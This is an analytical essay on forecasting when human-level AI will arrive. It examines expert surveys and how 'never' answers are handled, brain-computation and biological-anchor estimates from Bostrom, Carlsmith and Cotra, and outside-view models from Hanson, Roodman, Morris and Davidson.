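A median can include "never" answers by ranking them after the latest year. If a share q of the group says "never", the median of the whole group is the year by which a fraction 0.5/(1 − q) of the dated answers fall. For the 50% year, this fraction is 0.5/0.959, or 52%, so the published 2040 probably changes little. For the 90% year, it is 0.5/0.835, or 60%, so the median moves about 14 places later, from between the 71st and 72nd answers to between the 85th and 86th.

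Counting "never" answers makes the median later, by an amount that depends on how far apart the answers near the middle of the list are. If ten experts gave 2045, 2050, 2060, 2070, 2080, 2100, 2150, 2200, never and never for the 90% year, the median would be 2090 with the "nevers" and 2075 without them. Late answers tend to be far apart, so a modest number of "nevers" can move a 90% date by decades while barely affecting a 50% date.

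ESPAI had no "never" box, but some people typed "never" or "infinity". In 2023, Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with 100 million years. Adamczewski reports that the median wait for a 90% chance of HLMI was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 years. Four "never" answers among 875 people, or about 0.5%, would produce almost exactly that mean. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5% answered "never". The two surveys questioned different people a decade apart, but the box probably explains much of the difference.

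Even those four answers may have had little effect on the published curve. Suppose someone answers 5 years, 20 years and never. The gamma curve that fits best by least squares matches the first two points and then climbs to 100%, although the respondent said that the probability of HLMI would never reach 90%. Missing the third point adds only (1.00 − 0.90)², or 0.01, to the total error. This may be why Grace and colleagues found that the size of the substitute number made no difference to their results.

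When a survey doesn't allow "never" as an answer, people give dates that contradict their other answers. Dreksler and colleagues didn't offer "never" in their fixed-probability question, and the public's median year for a 90% chance of AI with subjective experience was 2075. In a separate question, the public gave a median chance of 25% that such an AI would never exist. Anyone who puts that chance at 25% or more can't consistently give a 90% chance by any year, so about half of the public sample had no year to give that fit their beliefs. Asking separately for the chance of "never", as they did, at least makes the contradiction visible.

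### Adamczewski's reanalysis of ESPAI

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the published dates depended on the analysts' choices. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three of each respondent's points, took the median of the curves instead of the mean, and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
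|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His table gives 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, though his text and the original survey give 2116.

The choice of curve hardly affected the group's result, which looked nearly the same with flexible curves or a different measure of error. Some individual gamma fits were terrible, but most were acceptable. Taking the median instead of the mean made the group's curve steeper but left the separate 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL close to the published ones. Most of the 26-year shift from 2047 to 2073 must therefore come from pooling the two questions.

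Adamczewski argues for pooling because both questions ask about essentially the same event and readers will remember only one date. Of 20 articles he checked that cited the survey, seven reported either result. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the much later FAOL date. He has only moderate confidence that pooling is an improvement, and very low confidence in preferring the median to the mean.

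The case for pooling is weaker if the FAOL answers are late because respondents had just been thinking about the hardest jobs to automate. Pooling then gives half the weight to distorted answers. It also produces a date for a milestone nobody was asked about. Someone who wants a forecast of HLMI as ESPAI defined it would do better to quote 2040 and 2057, the dates from the two forms of the HLMI question, and report the FAOL date separately.

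Adamczewski is more confident about another change, showing how much respondents disagree. Readers can easily mistake the narrow band around the average curve in the published graphs for the range of opinion. The band shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, so it shrinks as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much. In his pooled analysis, the median chance of full automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents put it below 1% and another quarter above 60%.

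## Checking a date drawn from computing power and the brain

Combining answers, by any method, doesn't show whether anyone had good reasons for them. Demski did explain his reasoning, which started from hardware and added a few years for software. Several philosophers have reasoned similarly. They estimate how much computation the brain performs, extend the trend in computing power until machines match it, and then add time to create the software.

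### Turing's forecast for 2000

In the philosophy journal *Mind*, Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the "imitation game" so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions. This is a much easier milestone than HLMI.

Turing based his estimate on memory rather than speed. Estimates of the brain's storage ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end, supposed that most of it held visual impressions, and thought 10⁹ bits would be enough for the imitation game, at least against a blind opponent. Engineers could already provide 10⁷ bits, so memory had to grow a hundredfold in the fifty years he allowed. He thought machines were probably fast enough already, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

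That left the programming, which he considered the main problem. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could produce

60 × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits,

which would just fill the memory if they never threw anything away. The sum assumes that the sixty people know what to write. Turing wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming a simple "child" machine and then teaching it. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep the changes that helped. This resembles evolution, but should be faster because an experimenter can work out why a machine failed. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his forecast.

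By 2000 an ordinary personal computer could store far more than 10⁹ bits (125 megabytes), but nobody had a program that played the imitation game to Turing's standard. GPT-4.5, which most judges took for a human, came out in 2025. Its developers relied on learning, as Turing had recommended, so he seems to have been right about the method. But he seems to have greatly underestimated the memory needed, since the model is far larger than 125 megabytes.

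### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted operations per second instead. He set out a case for expecting superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, by about 2033. His estimate for the brain was

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second,

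which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He treated this as roughly an upper limit, because large groups of neurons often fire together and a program might not need to simulate each one. For a lower limit he used a figure from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the retina with programs that find edges in images. Scaled up to the whole brain, Moravec's comparison gave 10¹⁴. To get by with so little, programmers would have to replace each group of about a thousand neurons with something cheaper. Bostrom conceded that they might learn how to do this only after building a whole brain the expensive way.

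The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. If speed doubles every d years, it reaches R operations a second in the year

1998 + d × log₂(R / (1.5 × 10¹²)).

Moravec's figure is about 67 times the speed of the 1997 machine, which takes six doublings. Bostrom's rounded figure takes sixteen.

| Operations a second needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
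|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Moravec) | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 10¹⁷ (Bostrom, rounded) | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ (Bostrom, unrounded) | 2015 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ (very detailed simulation) | 2022 | 2033 | 2045 |

Using doubling times of 12 and 18 months, Bostrom published dates of 2004 to 2008 for the lower limit and 2015 to 2024 for the upper. The dates for the upper limit match his unrounded figure. The last row comes from a postscript he added in 2005 about a Swiss project with IBM that planned to model individual neurons in great detail.

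Multiplying the estimate of the brain's computing power by ten adds 3.3 doublings, or three to five years. A thousandfold disagreement therefore moves the date by only ten to fifteen years. The doubling time matters more for distant targets. Lengthening it from 12 to 18 months adds three years to the date for Moravec's figure and eight years to the date for 10¹⁷.

Bostrom also allowed up to ten years for AI researchers to get machines as fast as the best supercomputers. For the software, he made "a wild guess" that within about fifteen years, by 2012, neuroscientists would know enough about how the brain works for programmers to imitate it. Since a human-level machine needs both hardware and software,

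arrival year = the later of (hardware year + delay) and (software year).

With Bostrom's numbers, AI researchers get the necessary hardware between 2004 and 2034. If the software takes fifty years instead of fifteen, the estimated date is 2047 for every brain estimate and doubling time he considered. The software guess can move the date more than any other input, because exponential growth in computing power limits the effect of an error in the brain estimate to a few years but has no such effect on errors in the software guess.

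Bostrom was optimistic about software partly because of an experiment in which researchers rerouted visual signals into the part of newborn ferrets' brains that normally handles hearing, and that part became sensitive to visual features. He inferred that the cortex learns most of its skills by a few general rules, perhaps only two or three, so programmers would not have to copy much inborn structure. This is evidence that the software could be simple, but even simple software can take people a very long time to find.

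Supercomputers improved on the schedule Bostrom had predicted. In 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which passed Moravec's figure and implied a doubling time of about 13 months. By 2020 the fastest machine had passed Bostrom's figure too. The software did not arrive by 2012. In 2008 he had already written that AI had seen no major breakthrough and that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. He explained that he had outlined "the case for" an early date without meaning to deny that there was a case against it.

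He also misjudged which software would work. In 1997 he wrote that backpropagation, a way of training a neural network by tracing its errors back through its connections, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train the largest AI models.

### Chalmers's arguments from emulation and evolution

In 2010 Chalmers rejected hardware trends as a guide to the date. He thought the biggest bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close to finding them. He noted that Yudkowsky had used hardware trends in a 1996 article to predict a singularity by 2021, and had later marked the article obsolete. Chalmers instead gave two arguments that human-level AI is possible and will come "before long", meaning within centuries.

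The emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that AI will exist before long, unless something prevents it. Chalmers bases the first premise on biology, since every organ appears to consist of parts that interact according to laws. Someone who believes that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain could deny this premise. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this form of it. For the second premise, he argues that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as its makers like, and that biologists keep getting better at understanding and simulating living machines. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour. An emulation that behaved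 like a person would count as intelligent even if it understood nothing.

Only the second premise is about timing, and the reasons for it mostly concern what is possible. A 2024 survey of neuroscientists gives a better idea of the wait. The median year by which they gave human brain emulation a 50% chance was 2125. That fits "within centuries", but not Ray Kurzweil's prediction, cited by Chalmers, that human-level AI would arrive by 2030, partly through copying the brain.

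The evolutionary argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long.

Chalmers reasons that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. He accepts that a critic could say evolution needed enormous luck. Evolution's success on Earth does little to answer this critic, because any species that can ask how much luck was needed must come from a planet where evolution succeeded, even if it failed on a billion others.

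Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI by 2040, but he put its chance before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half", so his median probably fell between those years. Neither argument yields these dates, which seem to rest on his judgment of how far away the algorithms were. Anyone who shared that judgment then should now expect an earlier date, because learning algorithms have since produced systems that do a large share of human mental work.

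### Carlsmith's estimate and the cost of training

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, revisited the estimates of brain computation for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has since changed its name. Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- **Mechanistic:** count the operations needed to model the brain's neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what it can do. Bostrom's multiplication is a simple version.
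- **Functional:** take a part of the brain whose work machines can already imitate and scale up, as Moravec did with the retina.
- **Limit:** combine the brain's energy use with the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit, which gives a ceiling.
- **Communication:** infer the computation from how much information moves around the brain. Carlsmith discussed this method only briefly.

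He relied most on mechanistic estimates and found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, per second) plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He warned that his choice of experts may have favoured low figures. His plausible range spans a factor of ten thousand, wider than the gap between Moravec's and Bostrom's estimates 23 years earlier.

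In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform 4 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith stressed that this did not mean human-level AI was close. Computers also need enough memory and fast enough access to it, and somebody has to create the software. In machine learning, creating the software means training it, which takes far more computation than running the finished system. One image classifier needed about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and a billion times as much, 10¹⁹, to train.

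Training turns computation and data into software that nobody knows how to write by hand. A forecaster can therefore replace Bostrom's guess about software with an estimate of how much computation training will take. Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 draft report, using her colleague Carlsmith's work on the brain. She asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her six "biological anchors", which Epoch AI summarises, are different guesses at how much computation that training would take with 2020 methods.

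| Anchor | Typical total FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| What one brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

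The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. The "horizon" is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. The short horizon runs from a second to about 17 minutes, the medium one from there to 12 days, and the long one from 12 days to 32 years.

Cotra raised the first anchor well above a simple count of the brain's computation, partly because engineers' products are usually less efficient than nature's. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs only about 10²⁴ FLOP in 32 years. Google's language model PaLM had used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training by 2022 and was far below human level, so she was right not to use the simple count.

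She then projected how fast algorithms would improve, computing would get cheaper and developers' budgets would grow. This gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 90% only after 2100.

### Which input made 2052 too late

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with later data. He traced most of her error to her assumption about algorithmic progress, which is how much less computation developers need each year to get the same result.

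| Growth per year | Cotra assumed | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both together | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 is her combined figure divided by 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how much the growth rate matters. Training the language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, is about 300 billion times as large. Training runs would reach that anchor in 2041 if their computing power grew 3.6-fold a year, and in 2031 if it grew 10.7-fold. (Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow and gave weight to anchors that required more computing.) Making the anchor ten times larger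 adds less than two years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster. The anchor takes more neuroscience to estimate than any other figure in the model, but it hardly affects the date, as in Bostrom's calculation.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to reach a fixed result halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. But image recognition was by then an easy task with few improvements left to find, while progress on the hardest tasks was much faster.

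A revised version of her model that uses the later growth figures gives a date of about 2030. Alexander points out that this matches current expectations. The match is weak support for the model because forecasters can adjust inputs until they get a date they already believe. The AI Futures Project, a current forecasting group, keeps the idea of a required amount of computation but no longer derives it from the brain. It uses the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete to estimate when AI will replace a leading company's programmers.

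### Grind or insight

Cotra's model assumes that more computation and steady improvement will be enough. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) distinguish between goals that require grind, which is work and resources applied with confidence that they will be enough, and goals that require insight, which is a new and unexpected idea. People can predict grind fairly well because the efforts of many engineers average out into a regular trend such as Moore's Law. They can't predict nearly as well when someone will have the insight needed to solve a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was then unsolved.

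Most forecasts based on Moore's Law assume that AI needs only grind, meaning sustained work rather than new insights. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the trend can't justify this assumption. It can show when computers will reach 10¹⁷ operations a second, but readers still have to trust the forecaster's judgment that such a machine will lead to AI. They thought the case for grind was convincing for brain emulation but for few other routes.

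Bostrom blamed a lack of hardware for AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s. Computing got cheaper, but research budgets shrank just as fast, so AI researchers still had machines with roughly the processing power of an insect's brain. This explains why good ideas might have failed at the time. Epoch AI notes that researchers proposed many of today's successful methods decades before there was enough computing power to make them competitive. Backpropagation is one of these methods.

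Progress since 2020 has looked mostly incremental. Alexander argues that it came from giant data centres and measurable gains in efficiency, and that the relationship between a model's size and its performance has largely held. Yudkowsky had objected to Cotra's model partly because he expected some new approach to make her calculations irrelevant. The closest development to that came in 2024, when developers began letting models do much more computation while answering a question. Alexander considers this important but not a break with the existing approach.

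Still, more computing power accounts for only about half of the 10.7-fold yearly growth. Better algorithms contribute a factor of 3.0, or 46% on a logarithmic scale, and researchers had to think of those improvements. When thousands of researchers each find small improvements, the total can grow as steadily as chip production, and a forecaster can treat it as grind without knowing what the next idea will be. The trend would break, however, if progress depended on one missing idea that nobody could work around. That has not happened since 2020, but the stricter definitions of HLMI remain unmet, and the remaining tasks may need such an idea.

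### What Ord and Bostrom say now

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, told Wiblin (2026) in a July interview that people consistently make big mistakes when they think about AGI timelines, and went through fourteen of them. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will begin to transform the world and that nobody should feel sure, because "there just isn't enough evidence to pin it down." He thinks people can act without waiting for certainty, and asks how they can plan wisely while the date stays deeply uncertain.

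Bostrom's more recent work is less about predicting the date. According to a 2014 magazine profile, he thought people could well develop human-level AI "within the next fifty to sixty years". About ten years later, the same journalist wrote that the horizon had shrunk to five or six years, though this reflects a change in general expectations more than any calculation by Bostrom. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks instead when superintelligence *should* arrive, given the interests of people alive today. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and concludes that moving quickly is often worth even a high chance of catastrophe. This conclusion is about what people should choose and doesn't forecast when superintelligence will arrive.

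## Checking a date drawn from the pattern of history

A forecaster who doubts that anyone can count the brain's operations, or guess when programmers will find the right idea, can look at history instead. This approach, called the outside view, forecasts an event from the record of similar events and ignores most details of the case. Economists have tried it using the growth of the world economy, a historian using an index of what societies can do, and a researcher at a grantmaker using how long ambitious technologies usually take.

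### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divided two million years of economic history into a few periods of steady growth. He relied mainly on estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output in prehistory, but population estimates give a rough idea of it because most people lived close to subsistence until recently.

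In each of Hanson's periods, or modes, output doubles at a constant rate. He joined an old mode producing x to a new one producing y with the formula

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

If a is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger a makes the economy switch abruptly to the bigger of the two, and a value near zero makes it switch slowly. The best fit gave an a of 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, and 0.094 for industry, which also made farms more productive.

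| Mode | Time to double world output | Became the larger part of the economy | Doublings it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | More than 9.2 so far |

The slow changeover explains the odd-looking date of 2020 for industry. When Hanson wrote, the economy was still doubling only about every 15 years.

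To date the next mode, Hanson assumed that industry would last for about as many doublings as some earlier mode. If it dominates from 2020 and matches farming, the next mode takes over around

2020 + 7.6 × 6.3 ≈ 2068.

He repeated this with other ways of counting, and with a still earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about 16 times over 550 million years.

| Method | If industry lasts like farming | Like hunting | Like brain growth |
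|---|---|---|---|
| Formula above, doublings while a mode dominates | 2067 | 2075 | 2120 |
| Formula above, all doublings a mode adds | 1976 | 1996 | 2072 |
| Simple sum of four modes | 2032 | 2066 | 2162 |

The simple sum needs an extra growth mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years. If industry lasts only as long as this extra mode, the date is 1963. Three of the ten dates had therefore passed before Hanson published, and the other seven span 130 years. He concluded that a new mode was likely within a century, though in another version of the abstract he wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" one.

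By the formula above, each mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before, so Hanson expected the next mode to double output every one to three weeks. Within six years of anyone noticing the new mode, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The simple-sum model then predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The model with gradual changeovers predicted 22-fold growth, because it put the arrival of industry around 2060 instead of 2020. But it got industry's doubling time almost exactly right, so Hanson judged timing estimates less reliable than estimates of growth rates, which is a serious weakness when the models are used to predict a date.

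Hanson's other work from the same year shows how much the estimated date depends on the choice of model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message from June, he wrote that a faster mode of growth might come within about 50 years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), an essay from the same month, he modeled growth through the supply of investment, which people's impatience normally limits, and put the change about a century and a half away.

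None of these is strictly a date for HLMI. The data measure only economic output, and Hanson suggested computers that replace most human labor as just one possible cause of the next growth mode, along with advanced nanotechnology.

### Roodman's accelerating curve

The same record can also look like one continuous acceleration. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* presents this as the main alternative to separate modes. In the simplest version, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

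growth rate = s × Yᴮ,

where Y is world output and s and B are positive constants. Suppose B is one half. Each time output quadruples, the growth rate doubles, so the next quadrupling takes half as long. If one takes 100 years, the following ones take 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 200 years. The curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and put the resulting date in their title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". That date has now passed. Hanson's best fit of this kind to world output reached infinity in 2004. It missed the data by 10% on average, against 1.8% for his four modes, but the comparison favors the modes because they have eight adjustable numbers, while such a curve has two or three.

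The economist David Roodman (2020) revived the approach for Open Philanthropy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. He added random variation, so the model gives a range of possible futures instead of a single date. A colleague's post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, reports the result as a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043. At 30%, output doubles every 2.6 years. A commenter in the paper's forum discussion restated the result as a 50% chance of an "infinite explosion" before 2047. Output can't be infinite, so the forecast of 30% growth is more useful.

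In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a technical version posted in May 2026, Roodman presents the model as an outside view for testing the usual expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. That expectation is based on slowing population growth and on poorer countries catching up.

The best reason to doubt the 2043 date is that growth has not sped up since about 1880. Roodman's colleague attributes this to the end of a feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop ended when richer populations stopped growing in step with output. In the copy of the article published by Open Philanthropy, Roodman replied to the general worry that earlier slowdowns had each ended in a burst of innovation, but that nobody can be sure whether this one will.

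AI could restore the loop, because output can buy more machines even when it no longer produces more people. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* notes that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can replace labor very effectively. But then AI has to arrive before growth takes off, and the record of output doesn't indicate when it will. Someone who uses Roodman's curve to date HLMI is assuming that whatever restarts the acceleration will arrive in time for growth to follow the curve.

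### Morris's index of social development

Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford, used a broader measure than output in *Why the West Rules--For Now* (2010). He wanted to explain why Western countries came to dominate the world, and thought historians disagreed partly because they had never measured what they were trying to explain. He measured what he called social development, roughly a society's ability to master its surroundings and get things done.

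His companion document, *Social Development* (2010), sets out the steps:

1. Choose a few traits that historians can estimate for every period and that don't depend on one culture's taste. Morris used energy captured per person, the size of the largest city (as a sign of organization), capacity for war, and information technology.
2. Pick the most developed region in the East and in the West at each date. The Western one moved from the Middle East through the Mediterranean and northern Europe to North America.
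3. Give each trait up to 250 points, with 250 at roughly today's level, and add the four scores.

His scores go back to 14,000 BC. He also redrew the graphs with every score 10% or 20% higher or lower, to see whether errors of that size would change the pattern. On this scale, ancient Rome and China under the Song dynasty both climbed to a little over 40 points and then declined. East and West were level at about 43 in 1771. The West has since climbed to about 1,000.

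Morris then extended twentieth-century growth through the twenty-first. In this projection, the East catches up with the West in 2103, a date he called "wonderfully ridiculous" because of its precision. The index reaches about 5,000 by then, so one century adds four times as many points as the previous 15,000 years. Morris said this would imply cities of 140 million people and weapons that make nuclear bombs look like muskets. The fivefold rise over the century works out to only about 1.6% a year.

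Morris expected a race between two outcomes rather than a simple continuation of the line. One is the singularity described by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which people merge with machines and change becomes almost instantaneous. The other is "nightfall", a collapse worse than any before because people now have nuclear weapons. Mass migration, state failure, famine, epidemics and climate change had recurred in the great collapses of the past. Morris thought it impossible to say which outcome would win, though he hoped that people who understood earlier collapses could avoid another.

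Morris's date of 2103 is for the East overtaking the West, and he gave no year for machine intelligence. His index doesn't provide one either, because a score of 5,000 indicates a great deal of energy and information technology, but not whether any machine can think. Morris took the idea of thinking machines from Kurzweil, whose dates rest on trends in computing, so they are not a historian and a technologist who reached the same conclusion independently.

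The historian Kenneth Pomeranz (2011), in *How Big Should Historians Think?*, advised readers not to rely on Morris's index at all. Morris had named him as a leading defender of a rival view, so he had a stake in the dispute, but his objection is easy to check. Because every trait is scored against today's level, neither East nor West had even one point for war or for information technology as late as 1770. Energy use supplied 75% to 90% of the total score at most dates before industrialization. A 6% gap in energy use between East and West in 1800 was worth more than four times as many points as all the West's gains in warfare between 3000 BC and Napoleon. For most of its 15,000 years, the index mainly measures how much fuel and food people used, so it is a poor basis for extrapolating anything about minds.

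### Davidson's base rates

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) drew much less from history. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, and who has since learned only how much effort went into it and that nobody has succeeded. He asked what chance that person should give to AGI by 2036. He defined AGI as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

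He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician illustrated with the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by considering every possible value of that chance equally likely. After N failures in a row, the chance of success at the next trial is 1/(N + 2). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, which gives 1/66 for 2021. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is

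65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%,

because nearly everything cancels. That leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. In general, the chance of success within m further years is m/(N + m + 1). The same sum at the end of 2026, with 70 failures and ten years to go, gives 10/81, or 12%.

Davidson thought the 20% far too high. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten, which is implausible for an ambitious research project. The rule's results also depend on the length of a trial. Counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year chance from 91% to 99%.

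His remedy was to choose a lower chance for the first trial. If that chance is 1/F, and the other settings stay the same, the formula becomes

P = m / (N + m + F − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where F is 2. Davidson's central choice was 300, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 4% and makes the starting date much less important. The table applies the formula to three starting dates he considered: the Industrial Revolution, Dartmouth, and the time when researchers could first afford roughly as much computing power as a brain has.

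| Counting starts in | Failures by the end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, Laplace's rule | AGI by 2036, first-year chance of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 220 | 7% | 3% |
| 1956 | 64 | 20% | 4% |
| 2000 | 20 | 43% | 5% |

The hard part is choosing F. Davidson looked to history for classes of projects that AGI resembles. One was ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 completed examples, which took a median of 75 years. Taken alone, that suggests an F of about 76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But the list leaves out projects still under way, so it probably makes the typical wait look too short. Another class was technology that transforms work and society, which appears so rarely that the chance in any one year should be low. In an example with made-up figures, Davidson supposed that hard problems in computer science might suggest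 an F of 61, while a cautious reading of scientific milestones might allow an F as high as 950. The formula gives an 11% chance for the first and just under 2% for the second.

Davidson chose a range of 100 to 1,000 for F and called all his arguments for it fairly weak. He also tried replacing calendar years with researchers' working years or growth in computing power as the unit for counting trials. Both were growing fast, so the next 16 years would contain more trials. His central estimate rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researchers' working years and 15% with computing power. He then averaged the versions, using weights set by intuition and giving some weight to AGI being impossible.

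| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Even the high estimate never reaches 50% this century, so these probabilities are far lower than those in the surveys. They leave out nearly everything that survey respondents know, including how capable AI already is. Davidson intended them as a starting point to adjust for such evidence. Raising the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 50% would require evidence about 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The progress since 2021 may well be that strong, but concluding that it is means going beyond the outside view.

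Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains the method with diagrams. A reader of the version on LessWrong objected that AI research has no clear first trial, so a probability for it is meaningless. Davidson's report had already partly addressed this. He accepted that research isn't a series of identical trials, but found that models in which researchers must complete several steps in order agree with his to within a factor of two after a few decades. The objection does show that little can be said about F except by analogy.

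### If history had gone differently

Armstrong and colleagues devised the counterfactual resiliency check to test forecasts that extend a pattern without explaining it. They imagine that history had gone slightly differently and ask whether the pattern would still have held. If it wouldn't, the forecaster may have treated an accidental pattern as a law.

They applied the check to Hanson's argument. Climate or geography could have confined early humans to a few places and changed the dates of hunting and farming. The ancient Greeks might have begun an industrial revolution, probably a slower one, or Europe might have lacked coal and industrialized much later. Details of modern society could also make AI much easier or harder to reach. Moore's Law held up better, because it is hard to imagine technological civilization continuing without it, except perhaps in a world without free markets.

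Hanson's paper, written years before the check, contains the start of a reply. He suggested that a new mode may become possible only when the economy is big enough, or that a bigger economy gets more chances to discover one. In that case, slower growth would increase the number of years before each transition but not the number of doublings, which is what he counted.

A rough calculation partly supports Hanson. If industry had begun in the time of the emperor Augustus, about 1,750 years early, farming would have lasted 1.9 fewer doublings, at 909 years per doubling. The forecast for the next mode would then move by 12 years if industry doubles output every 6.3 years, or by 29 years if it takes 15. Because the modern economy grows so quickly, a historical accident that moved the start of industry by many centuries would change the forecast by only a few decades. Hanson's dates depend more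 on which of his models he chooses than on such an accident. The check casts more doubt on the assumption that another mode is coming than on the dates, since a pattern with so few transitions can stop.

Roodman partly builds the check into his model, because its random variation represents other ways history might have gone. The variation doesn't cover a change in the rule itself, such as people having fewer children as they grow richer.

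Morris would say that his pattern passes this test. He opened his book with an imagined 1848 in which a Chinese governor sails to London to dictate peace terms, then argued that geography made the real outcome much more likely. Europe is about 3,000 miles from the Americas by sea and China about 6,000, so Europeans were likely to get there first once ships could cross oceans. Morris thought the Chinese would eventually have reached the Americas too. But his argument concerns the order of events and allows their dates to move by centuries, so it doesn't support a date found by extending a curve to 2100.

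Davidson's estimates depend least on the details of the past, because he claims so little. If his 11 technologies had typically taken 40 years instead of 75, that class alone would suggest a 13% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 7% if they had taken 150 years.

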